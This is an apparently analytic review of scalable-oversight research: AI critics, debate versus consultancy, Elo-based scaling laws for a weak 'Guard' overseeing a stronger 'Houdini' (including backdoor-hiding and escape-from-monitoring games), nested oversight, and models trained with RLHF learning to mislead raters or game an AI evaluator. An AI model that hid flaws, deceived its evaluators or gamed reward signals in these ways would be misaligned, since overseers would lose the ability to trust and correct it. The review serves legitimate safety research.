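For most of the training data, contractors added a subtle bug to ChatGPT's code and wrote an explanation as if they had caught it in review. The researchers asked them to make sure an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. Raters agreed less when ranking critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse.

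CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the models' critiques to human critiques 63% of the time. Larger critics missed fewer inserted bugs. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT through size alone.

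A human rater had already caught the naturally occurring bugs, so they were easier to find than average. Neither set contained the kind of bug that worries skeptics most, one that a model produces by itself and people usually miss. Another of the paper's experiments comes closer. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of them not code. Where the critic claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, they found a problem that serious in 6% of cases.

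This is some of the best evidence for proponents, because the critic drew attention to problems in real training data that people had missed. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. A persuasive critique may also lead a contractor to mark down a good answer.

Critics also raise false alarms. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also to include trivial complaints or bugs that didn't exist. Suppose 10 out of 100 programs contain a serious bug. A cautious critic catches 6 of them and wrongly flags 4 sound programs, while a talkative one catches 9 and wrongly flags 30. If the reviewer checks every flag, the talkative critic is better. But if she accepts half of the false alarms, she rejects 15 sound programs instead of 2, and the reward model learns to penalize good code. McAleese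 and colleagues built a search procedure that let them adjust the balance between missed bugs and false alarms. They generated many critiques and picked the one with the highest reward-model score after adding a bonus for each problem it mentioned. They did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

Contractors using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They also raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did. They deleted the critic's comments more often than they added their own, so they mainly filtered its output. Proponents can say that the method is supposed to work this way. But the programs were short snippets that contractors could run, which made the critic's claims easy to confirm. The researchers also never trained a coding model on the assisted judgments, because of the cost.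 They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics could introduce consistent new biases.

### When the AI is wrong

AI help may improve people's judgments where the AI is right and worsen them where it is wrong. The second effect, called over-reliance, is a serious problem that average accuracy can hide. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured both effects by asking people to check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time.

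The AI checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to when it was likely to be wrong. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of human raters. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then tested nine kinds of AI help on the low-confidence sentences, with different raters for each.

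Only one kind of AI help clearly improved accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotes, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters in the same round. They did better where the AI's own verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best of all where the AI was right (about 85%) but significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. With quotes alone and a majority vote, the combined system of people and AI reached 91.3% accuracy.

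This result is awkward for critique-based oversight because raters relied too much on the AI's reasoning about each claim, which was the closest thing in the study to a written critique. Proponents can reply that a critique should point people to something they can check, as the quotes did. Raters who saw two opposing AI arguments did not over-rely on them either, but the arguments did not help them.

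The quotes also stopped helping in a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than they were working alone.

The largest recent study found a similar problem in more areas. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents, lies told by models and questions of fact. Majority votes of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing perfectly between them would have given 78.0% accuracy.

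In one form of help, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, to 61.7%, because a 7.3-point gain on the items that Sonnet got right when it worked alone almost made up for a loss on the items it got wrong. On the items it got wrong, which were 34.7% of the total, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so the share of all items on which people could correct the model fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. In another form of help, Google's Gemini split up the task and filled in most of the parts. This raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but on the items that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

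On questions about whether a model was lying, raters picked the correct answer only 11% of the time when the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong but one of its other suggestions was right. They couldn't see the AI's ranking, so they weren't simply following it. On detailed unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with one form of help and to 84.9% with the other.

Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, not proven effects of the help. They also chose tasks on which models did poorly, so the assistant advising raters was often wrong. Neither form of help was a critic that looked for flaws in a finished answer. The pattern still fits Dai's view, with the AI swaying people in both directions. This influence would also worsen the training signal, because help that gives reviewers the AI's own blind spots would add to the hard-to-catch errors that *Automated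 Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts.

Better presentation doesn't necessarily make people more accurate at checking an AI's work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface that showed people a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

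### Critics in code review

Software companies already use AI critics to review code, and most of the available figures on these critics measure how often developers act on their comments. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers at one company marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which 60% to 70% of AI comments stayed unresolved. Neither figure measures how many serious bugs the critics caught, because a developer can resolve a trivial comment or ignore an important one.

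Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment in which 29 professional developers carried out 72 reviews of 12 small programs containing 48 planted problems. They asked each developer to review three different programs: one alone, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a perfect review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as AI-written.

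Developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 raised. With its help they found more minor problems than they did alone, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase. They also concentrated on the lines that the AI mentioned, whereas they looked much more widely in their unaided reviews. A critic that misses a bug may therefore draw the reviewer's attention away from it. Even the perfect review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

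This seems to conflict with the CriticGPT experiment, but GPT-4 had no special training as a critic here, and many of the planted problems concerned style or structure rather than wrong behavior. Tufano's result is evidence against the idea that any capable model will make a reviewer better at finding serious bugs, but much weaker evidence against trained critics.

Untrained models have become good at finding some kinds of planted error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. The systems missed partly different errors, which is some evidence against the prediction that AI reviewers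 will all miss the same ones. But Litvak did not count false alarms or test human reviewers, and we don't know how similar the planted errors are to those in real papers.

### Does the early pattern still hold?

The table compares the accuracy of people, AI and the two together in studies that measured all three on the same kind of task. The figures for people are for individuals in the first three rows and for majority votes of three in the last two.

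| Study | People alone | AI alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed stories | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |
| Jain and colleagues, low-confidence sentences, quotes only | 69.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, three suggested answers | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, task split into parts | 62.5% | about 63.4% | 64.5% |

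The early finding that AI critics help people find more flaws has mostly held up. The more important finding for oversight, that people with AI help clearly beat both people alone and the AI alone, has held up less well. In 2022, people with help beat the better of the two by about ten points. In the later studies the advantage was four points at most, and in one case people with help did worse than both people alone and the AI alone.

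These studies don't establish that help fades as models grow, because the tasks, the raters and the kinds of help all changed between them, and none varied the size of the assistant while people worked with it. Saunders and colleagues used their best model for all the assistance. McAleese and colleagues compared critics of different sizes but tested people only with CriticGPT. Someone could run the missing experiment with existing models by giving similar groups of people critics of increasing size and having each critic review work by a generator of its own size. Proponents expect the share of planted flaws that people catch to hold steady or rise. Even if it did, skeptics who expect a threshold would still expect it to fall as models grew further.

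## What happens when the judge is much weaker than the model?

Most people in the experiments with AI critics could have checked the work themselves, given enough time. Critique-based oversight also has to work when the judge can't, so researchers create a capability gap by hiding information from the judge, using a smaller AI model as the judge, or asking people about subjects they know little about. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy. Judges have usually done better with debate than with consultancy, but often no better than when they answer alone.

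### Hiding the text from the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* tested human judges on hard questions about science fiction stories of around 28,000 characters. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. In the consultancies, the researchers picked the expert's answer at random, so it was wrong half the time.

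Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The researchers estimated that even a perfectly informed judge would score about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed.

Judges made mistakes for different reasons in the two formats. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use the evidence well. The researchers expected that as the experts improved, judges would become more accurate in debate, because honest debaters would miss less, and less accurate in consultancy, because dishonest consultants would hide more. They noted, however, that dishonest debaters would improve too.

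Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 kept repeating quotes and rarely answered its opponent's points. It also lied so unconvincingly that judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question by making them more persuasive (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*). One model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge.

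| Experts and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*) | near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 experts, human judges (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*) | near 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, model judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

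Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the experts were. Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. With more persuasive consultants, the judges became less accurate. The debate result is the clearest support so far for the prediction that honest debaters gain an advantage as debaters improve.

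However, the result depends on verified quotes. The software checked every quote against the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified ones. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without such a system, a dishonest debater could make up a version of the story that supported the wrong answer, and the judge would have no way to tell. They expected debate in any field to need some kind of checkable evidence, and warned that stronger models may know things that no specific tool can easily verify.

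### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, set out to study judges that were less capable than the debaters as well as less informed. They used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5. Some tasks hid an article from the judge. In others, such as questions on mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so its only disadvantage was being a weaker model.

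Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When the researchers hid an article from the judge, debate also beat the judge's unaided guesses, except when the judge was Gemma 7B. But judges did best when they could read the article.

The advantage over the unaided judge mostly disappeared on text questions where the researchers hid nothing from the judge. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate ($p=0.037$), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and Kenton and colleagues thought it was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse with debate, but it was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters.

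Persuasive skill mattered less here too. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate. All debaters argued better for the correct answer than for a wrong one, but on the tasks without a hidden article, that advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Neither choosing the best of four arguments nor adding more rounds significantly changed accuracy. Kenton and colleagues called the results weakly promising and suggested that judges might have done better with training in judging debates, since developers mostly train models to answer questions directly.

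### How fair is the comparison with consultancy?

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But a real assistant isn't wrong half the time, as the consultant is in consultancy experiments.

The human consultancies of 2023 show how much this matters. Wrong consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those cases. To average 74% overall, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was right. If the consultant is right a fraction $q$ of the time, the judge's accuracy is therefore about

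$$0.88q + 0.60(1-q).$$

This reaches 84%, the accuracy of debate, when $q$ is about 0.86, so judges would do as well with a consultant who was right about 86% of the time as they did with a debate.

For training, though, how often the judge rewards wrong answers matters more than its average accuracy. On the same figures, consultancy would reward 40% of the wrong answers that a consultant argued for, compared with 16% for debate. A judge who agreed with everything a usually correct model said would look accurate, but the model would learn nothing from the judge's approval.

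Kenton and colleagues counted only the cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text questions without an article, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges accepted the consultant's answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In the equivalent version of debate, judges were slightly less accurate than with a consultant when the model's chosen answer was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

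Consultancy may also make judges too confident. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

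### Stronger models, from 2025 on

Newer experiments have replaced the assigned answers with a format closer to critique-based oversight. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, while a second copy acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with it. A weaker model that could see the whole problem then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

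The researchers tested five pairs of models, and each judge's score gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. Some of the pairs that improved had a wide gap in ability. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the visual puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, and they did not reject noticeably more right ones.

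Pairs gained only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs that gained nothing, judges checked solutions far less often after hearing from a critic, and took its disagreement on trust instead of testing it. People in the human studies similarly adopted the mistakes of the AI helping them. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, which supports Leike's simpler design of a single critique over a full debate, at least for judging finished work.

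Elasky and colleagues cautioned that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and said they could not fully separate the critic's advantage from other differences in ability. Their tasks were also clear-cut, since a judge can test an objection to a program by working through one input and can check a proposed rule for a visual puzzle against the examples.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 debate each other, with non-expert humans as judges. The researchers hid no source text from the judges. The debates covered scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and the researchers arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose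 between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among judges who talked to a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debates probably corrected some judges, but part of the gain in accuracy could have come from confusion. Judges choosing between two statements score 50% by guessing, and the debate group began almost nine points below that, so its accuracy would have risen to 50% even if the debates had only confused the judges into guessing. The group's final accuracy was 57.6%. The reported percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which puts the standard error of that score at about five points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several judges by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

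AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Both models already knew most of the answers, so a debate had more chances to mislead them than to correct them.

### Oversight as a contest between players

These studies compare a few pairs of models, but they don't give a curve for how oversight changes as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to draw one. They model oversight as a game between a weaker Guard, which tries to catch misbehavior, and a stronger Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each gets an Elo rating, the system that chess uses to predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the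 Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard rated 200 Elo points below its opponent wins about 24% of games. At 400 points below, it wins $1/(1+10)$, or about 9%, and at 800 points about 1%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which may differ a lot from general ability. Engels and colleagues measure general ability with Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks models by which answers users prefer, and propose a relationship between the two. Below some minimum general ability, a player has almost no skill at the game. Above it, game skill rises in a straight line until the player can't get any better, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. Suppose both sides are on the same straight stretch and each point of general ability adds half a point of game skill. A 400-point gap in general ability is then a 200-point gap in the game, and the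 Guard wins 24% of the time instead of 9%. If each point adds two points of game skill, the Guard wins 1% of the time.

The researchers first checked this pattern on a counting game with a known winning strategy, then fitted it to four oversight games. In Mafia, five villagers had to work out which player was secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge had to pick the right answer after two stronger models argued. In Backdoor Code, one AI hid a flaw in a program and another had to find it. In Wargames, an AI tried to escape from a fictional company and a monitoring AI tried to stop it, while a third model narrated.

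In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Wargames showed a similar pattern. In Mafia, both sides improved as they became more capable, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the attackers improved faster than the guards.

Backdoor Code is close to Leike's test of whether an agent can get a flawed program past an assisted supervisor. Within the range of models tested, the Guard had the advantage over an attacker (called Houdini) of equal general ability, which favors Leike's view. Even the strongest attackers beat the weakest Guards only about half the time. Stronger attackers won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, rather than because the working ones were harder to spot. But the attackers' rating rose faster with general ability than the Guards' did, so the fitted lines eventually cross, and beyond that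 point the attacker would have the advantage. The game also had no human supervisor, and its backdoors were often obvious to people.

### Nested oversight

If the judge is too weak to oversee the model directly, developers could try overseeing it in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. This resembles recursive reward modeling, but without a human judge at each level.

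Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of game skill for both sides. Let $D$ be the total gap in general ability, $n$ the number of equal steps, and $h$ the Guard's head start, meaning how far its game rating exceeds the Houdini's when the two are equally capable in general. The formula then becomes

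$$p(n) = \left(1+10^{(D/n-h)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

| Number of steps | Chance of success, 800-point gap, no head start | Chance of success, 800-point gap, 400-point head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

If the overseer has no head start, extra steps make oversight less likely to succeed, because each one adds another chance to fail and none is easy enough to make up for it. With a head start, splitting the gap between the overseer and the AI into more steps helps up to a point. Nested oversight can therefore increase an advantage the overseer already has, but can't create one. On this model, the proponents' claim that evaluation is easier than generation amounts to a claim that the head start $h$ is large.

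Using the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight of a model 400 Elo points stronger in general ability would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 9.4% in Wargames and 51.7% in Debate. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by choosing at random between two answers, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The Backdoor Code and Wargames figures are close to the simple Elo baseline of about 9%, but they depend on the lines fitted for each game, so they don't show that each extra point of general ability adds a point of game skill.

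The estimates for a 400-point gap also go beyond the data. The widest gap tested was 274 points on Chatbot Arena, between a Llama model with three billion parameters (rated 1103) and the ChatGPT model of early 2025 (1377). Chatbot Arena ratings, which the study uses to measure general ability, are based on which answers people prefer, so they measure approval. A skeptic who expects approval and quality to diverge has a reason to distrust the ratings, particularly for stronger models.

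The formula for nested oversight assumes that the steps are independent, but models of the same family may share blind spots, so a flaw that one overseer misses may get past the next. It also assumes that winning the game makes the stronger model trustworthy. Catching a backdoor in one program doesn't make the model that wrote it honest, so developers would still need a way to use a win to align the model. Engels and colleagues produced the misbehavior by prompting models to act as adversaries, and said that training them to be adversarial over time would be more realistic.

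Leike's plan, in which each generation helps align the next, would repeat this process many times. If each generation had a 10% chance of failing in a way that developers couldn't undo, the chance of keeping control would fall below half after seven generations. Leike relies on developers being able to recover from many failures by noticing them and retraining, which the Elo model doesn't account for.

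### AI consultants who settle their own disagreements

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, start from the possibility that a weak judge can't decide a debate. In their protocol, two stronger models with different answers look for the crux of their disagreement. For up to five rounds, each can keep its answer or adopt the other's, and the judge sees the result.

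The study used difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two consultants had initially answered correctly. Average accuracy across two pairs of consultants and two small judge models was as follows.

| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate consultancies | 57.0% |
| Judge after the consultants try to agree | 62.1% |
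| Stronger consultant alone | 64.6% |

At 49.2%, debate did no better than picking one of the two consultants at random. Collaboration did considerably better, but the judge contributed little, accepting the consultants' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. Collaboration beat the stronger consultant working alone by about three points with one pair of consultants, but did eight points worse with the other pair because they often talked each other into the wrong answer.

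Jiang and colleagues prove that collaboration beats debate when the judge is weak enough. They assume that the judge is less capable than the stronger consultant and that accuracy rises with capability. They also assume that a judge with no ability chooses at random between two answers, so its accuracy after a debate is 50%. Consultants who collaborate can beat 50% by agreeing on the truth, provided their confidence is a reasonable guide to when they are right. In the experiments, collaboration helped most with the weakest judges and did slightly worse than debate with stronger ones, which supports part of this argument.

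They also assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate is similarly vulnerable to fundamentally dishonest models, but an opponent in a debate at least has a reason to expose a lie, whereas two models that want the judge to accept a wrong answer can agree on it. The method may be useful for getting better answers from honest models, but using it for oversight means trusting the models that the judge was supposed to check, rather than the judge.

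### How well do these gaps imitate a superhuman model?

| How researchers make the gap | What the judge lacks | Main difference from a superhuman model |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a text | Facts that a quote can supply | The judge can follow every argument |
| Use a smaller model as the judge | Knowledge and reasoning ability | A small model may fail in ways that people don't |
| Ask people about unfamiliar subjects | Specialist knowledge | Human experts already understand the subject |

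Hiding a text from the judge is the least convincing way to imitate a judge weaker than the model, because the judge reasons as well as the debaters and needs only a few sentences of evidence that software can verify. Kenton and colleagues call this kind of limit artificial, and Jiang and colleagues consider missing information a poor proxy for missing ability. Debate's advantage shrank when researchers stopped hiding the text, which suggests that much of the early benefit came from debaters finding the right passage for the judge. Proponents can fairly reply that finding the right evidence is a large part of what a critic does. A reviewer with 50,000 lines of code to approve also lacks relevant facts, and a critic that points to the two lines that matter helps her in the same way.

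Using a smaller model as the judge tests reasoning more directly, but the result depends heavily on which model researchers choose. GPT-3.5 gained a little from Gemini's debates and Gemma 7B gained nothing, so judges below some level of ability seem unable to use the help. Nobody knows whether people judging a superhuman model would be more like GPT-3.5 or more like Gemma. Human judges did better than model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which gives proponents some reason to think that results with small models understate what people can do. Carro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though their human result is weak.

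A problem with all of these designs is that the dishonest debater was usually a model trained to be honest and helpful, so it had little practice at deception. Kenton et al. and Khan et al. both acknowledge this. GPT-4's poor performance as a liar in 2023 shows how strongly this lack of practice can affect the results. The honest side may have had an advantage because honest arguments are easier to defend, as Irving et al. hoped, or because training had made the models bad at lying.

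The arguments were also short. Khan and colleagues capped each transcript at 900 words, and Carro and colleagues allowed each debater three turns of 100 words. A judge can read that much closely, and a debater has little room for an obfuscated argument with dozens of steps. Skeptics who expect debate to fail when arguments get long would predict good results here, so these results are not evidence against their view.

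Proponents read the record as early evidence that weaker judges can learn from stronger models, that a critic helps them reject wrong answers, and that making debaters more persuasive hasn't yet made judges worse. Skeptics can point out that the benefit shrinks when the judge's handicap is a lack of ability, and that debate left small judges guessing on Jiang and colleagues' hardest comparison. Both readings fit the experiments, because the judges gained where they could check the decisive point themselves. Kenton and colleagues said a key uncertainty is whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge a superhuman AI's arguments.

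## What happens when models are trained to win their evaluators' approval?

In most of the debate experiments, researchers told a model which side to argue but did not train it against its judge. Khan and colleagues came closest by picking the most persuasive of up to 16 drafts, which is only about four bits of selection. Skeptics expect trouble when developers optimize much harder, because a longer search finds more of the evaluator's blind spots. A few experiments train models to win approval, and they differ mainly in who gives that approval and whether anyone in the training process knows the right answer.

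### Time-limited human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the skeptics' prediction on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which the researchers checked against an average of 34 tests per problem.

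Having people judge the model's outputs during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used stand-ins. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on human judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they observed that people checking code wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

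They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
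|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the model's answers in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the wrong answers were. The raters were still making an effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers based the reward on the true answers instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

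The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem was tidier and passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to spot.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and ended up disputing it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025) reports that the training code cut each story off after a few hundred words. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. Because the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't recognize a correct answer, training had little to reward except persuasive writing. When the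 researchers reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as its reward rose, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original setup.

The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a reasonable description of the oversight problem, but the experiment doesn't model it well. A superhuman model would have information that its evaluator lacks, whereas this model saw only as much of the story as the reward model did. A more informative experiment would show the whole story to the model being trained but not to the reward model. Chandna and colleagues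 don't report that experiment. They restored the cut text for both models, and accuracy stayed near chance without falling as reward rose.

They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have pushed the model toward dense code. They didn't rerun that training, so the programming result is in doubt but not overturned. They also accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

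*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. No rater in these experiments is known to have had an AI critic, so the results mainly count against the unaided claim, which Leike already doubts.

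### When the evaluator is also a model

A model can be trained much harder against an AI evaluator than against human ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on reasoning problems and rewarded it according to how an evaluator model answered questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, then leveled off. When the researchers kept training long past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The model had learned to write incorrect solutions that still made the evaluator answer "Yes", and its reasoning had become formulaic and detached from the problem.

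The researchers noticed the collapse because they had the right answers. A developer watching only the reward would have seen steady improvement throughout, which is a problem for any plan that relies on monitoring the training data for signs of failure. However, training stayed stable when the evaluator could see the true answer for just 1% of the problems. Proponents can take some encouragement from this, since experts might be able to judge one task in a hundred very carefully, but that helps only if the experts' judgments are right.

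Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained the checker along with the generator. Leike was one of the researchers. Their larger model, the prover, solved grade-school math problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. Training went in rounds:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
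2. They told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky, at random. They rewarded a helpful prover for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier, and a sneaky one for solutions that were incorrect and convinced it.
3. They went back to step 1 with the new solutions.

Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a solution, and let $q$ be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. In the version of the game that the researchers analyzed, the reward $r$ satisfies

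$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0) \quad \text{for all } v_1 \text{ and } v_2,$$

and among solutions that fit the role, a higher $v$ earns more. A helpful prover therefore gets more for a correct solution that the verifier scores at 0.1 than for a wrong one that it scores at 0.9. Approval can only break ties between correct solutions, so a helpful prover gains nothing by fooling the verifier. But computing $q$ requires an answer key. In ordinary RLHF, and in critique-based oversight, the developer has only something like $v$.

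The researchers wanted a helpful prover whose correct solutions the verifier accepts, and a verifier that no sneaky prover of the same kind can fool. They proved that the prover and verifier are at equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold, provided that the prover can be any function and the verifier commits to its strategy first. Real language models are more limited, and training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

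The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. This surprised the researchers, who had trained the prover to be clear to a small model, not to people. But people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because its mistakes became subtler.

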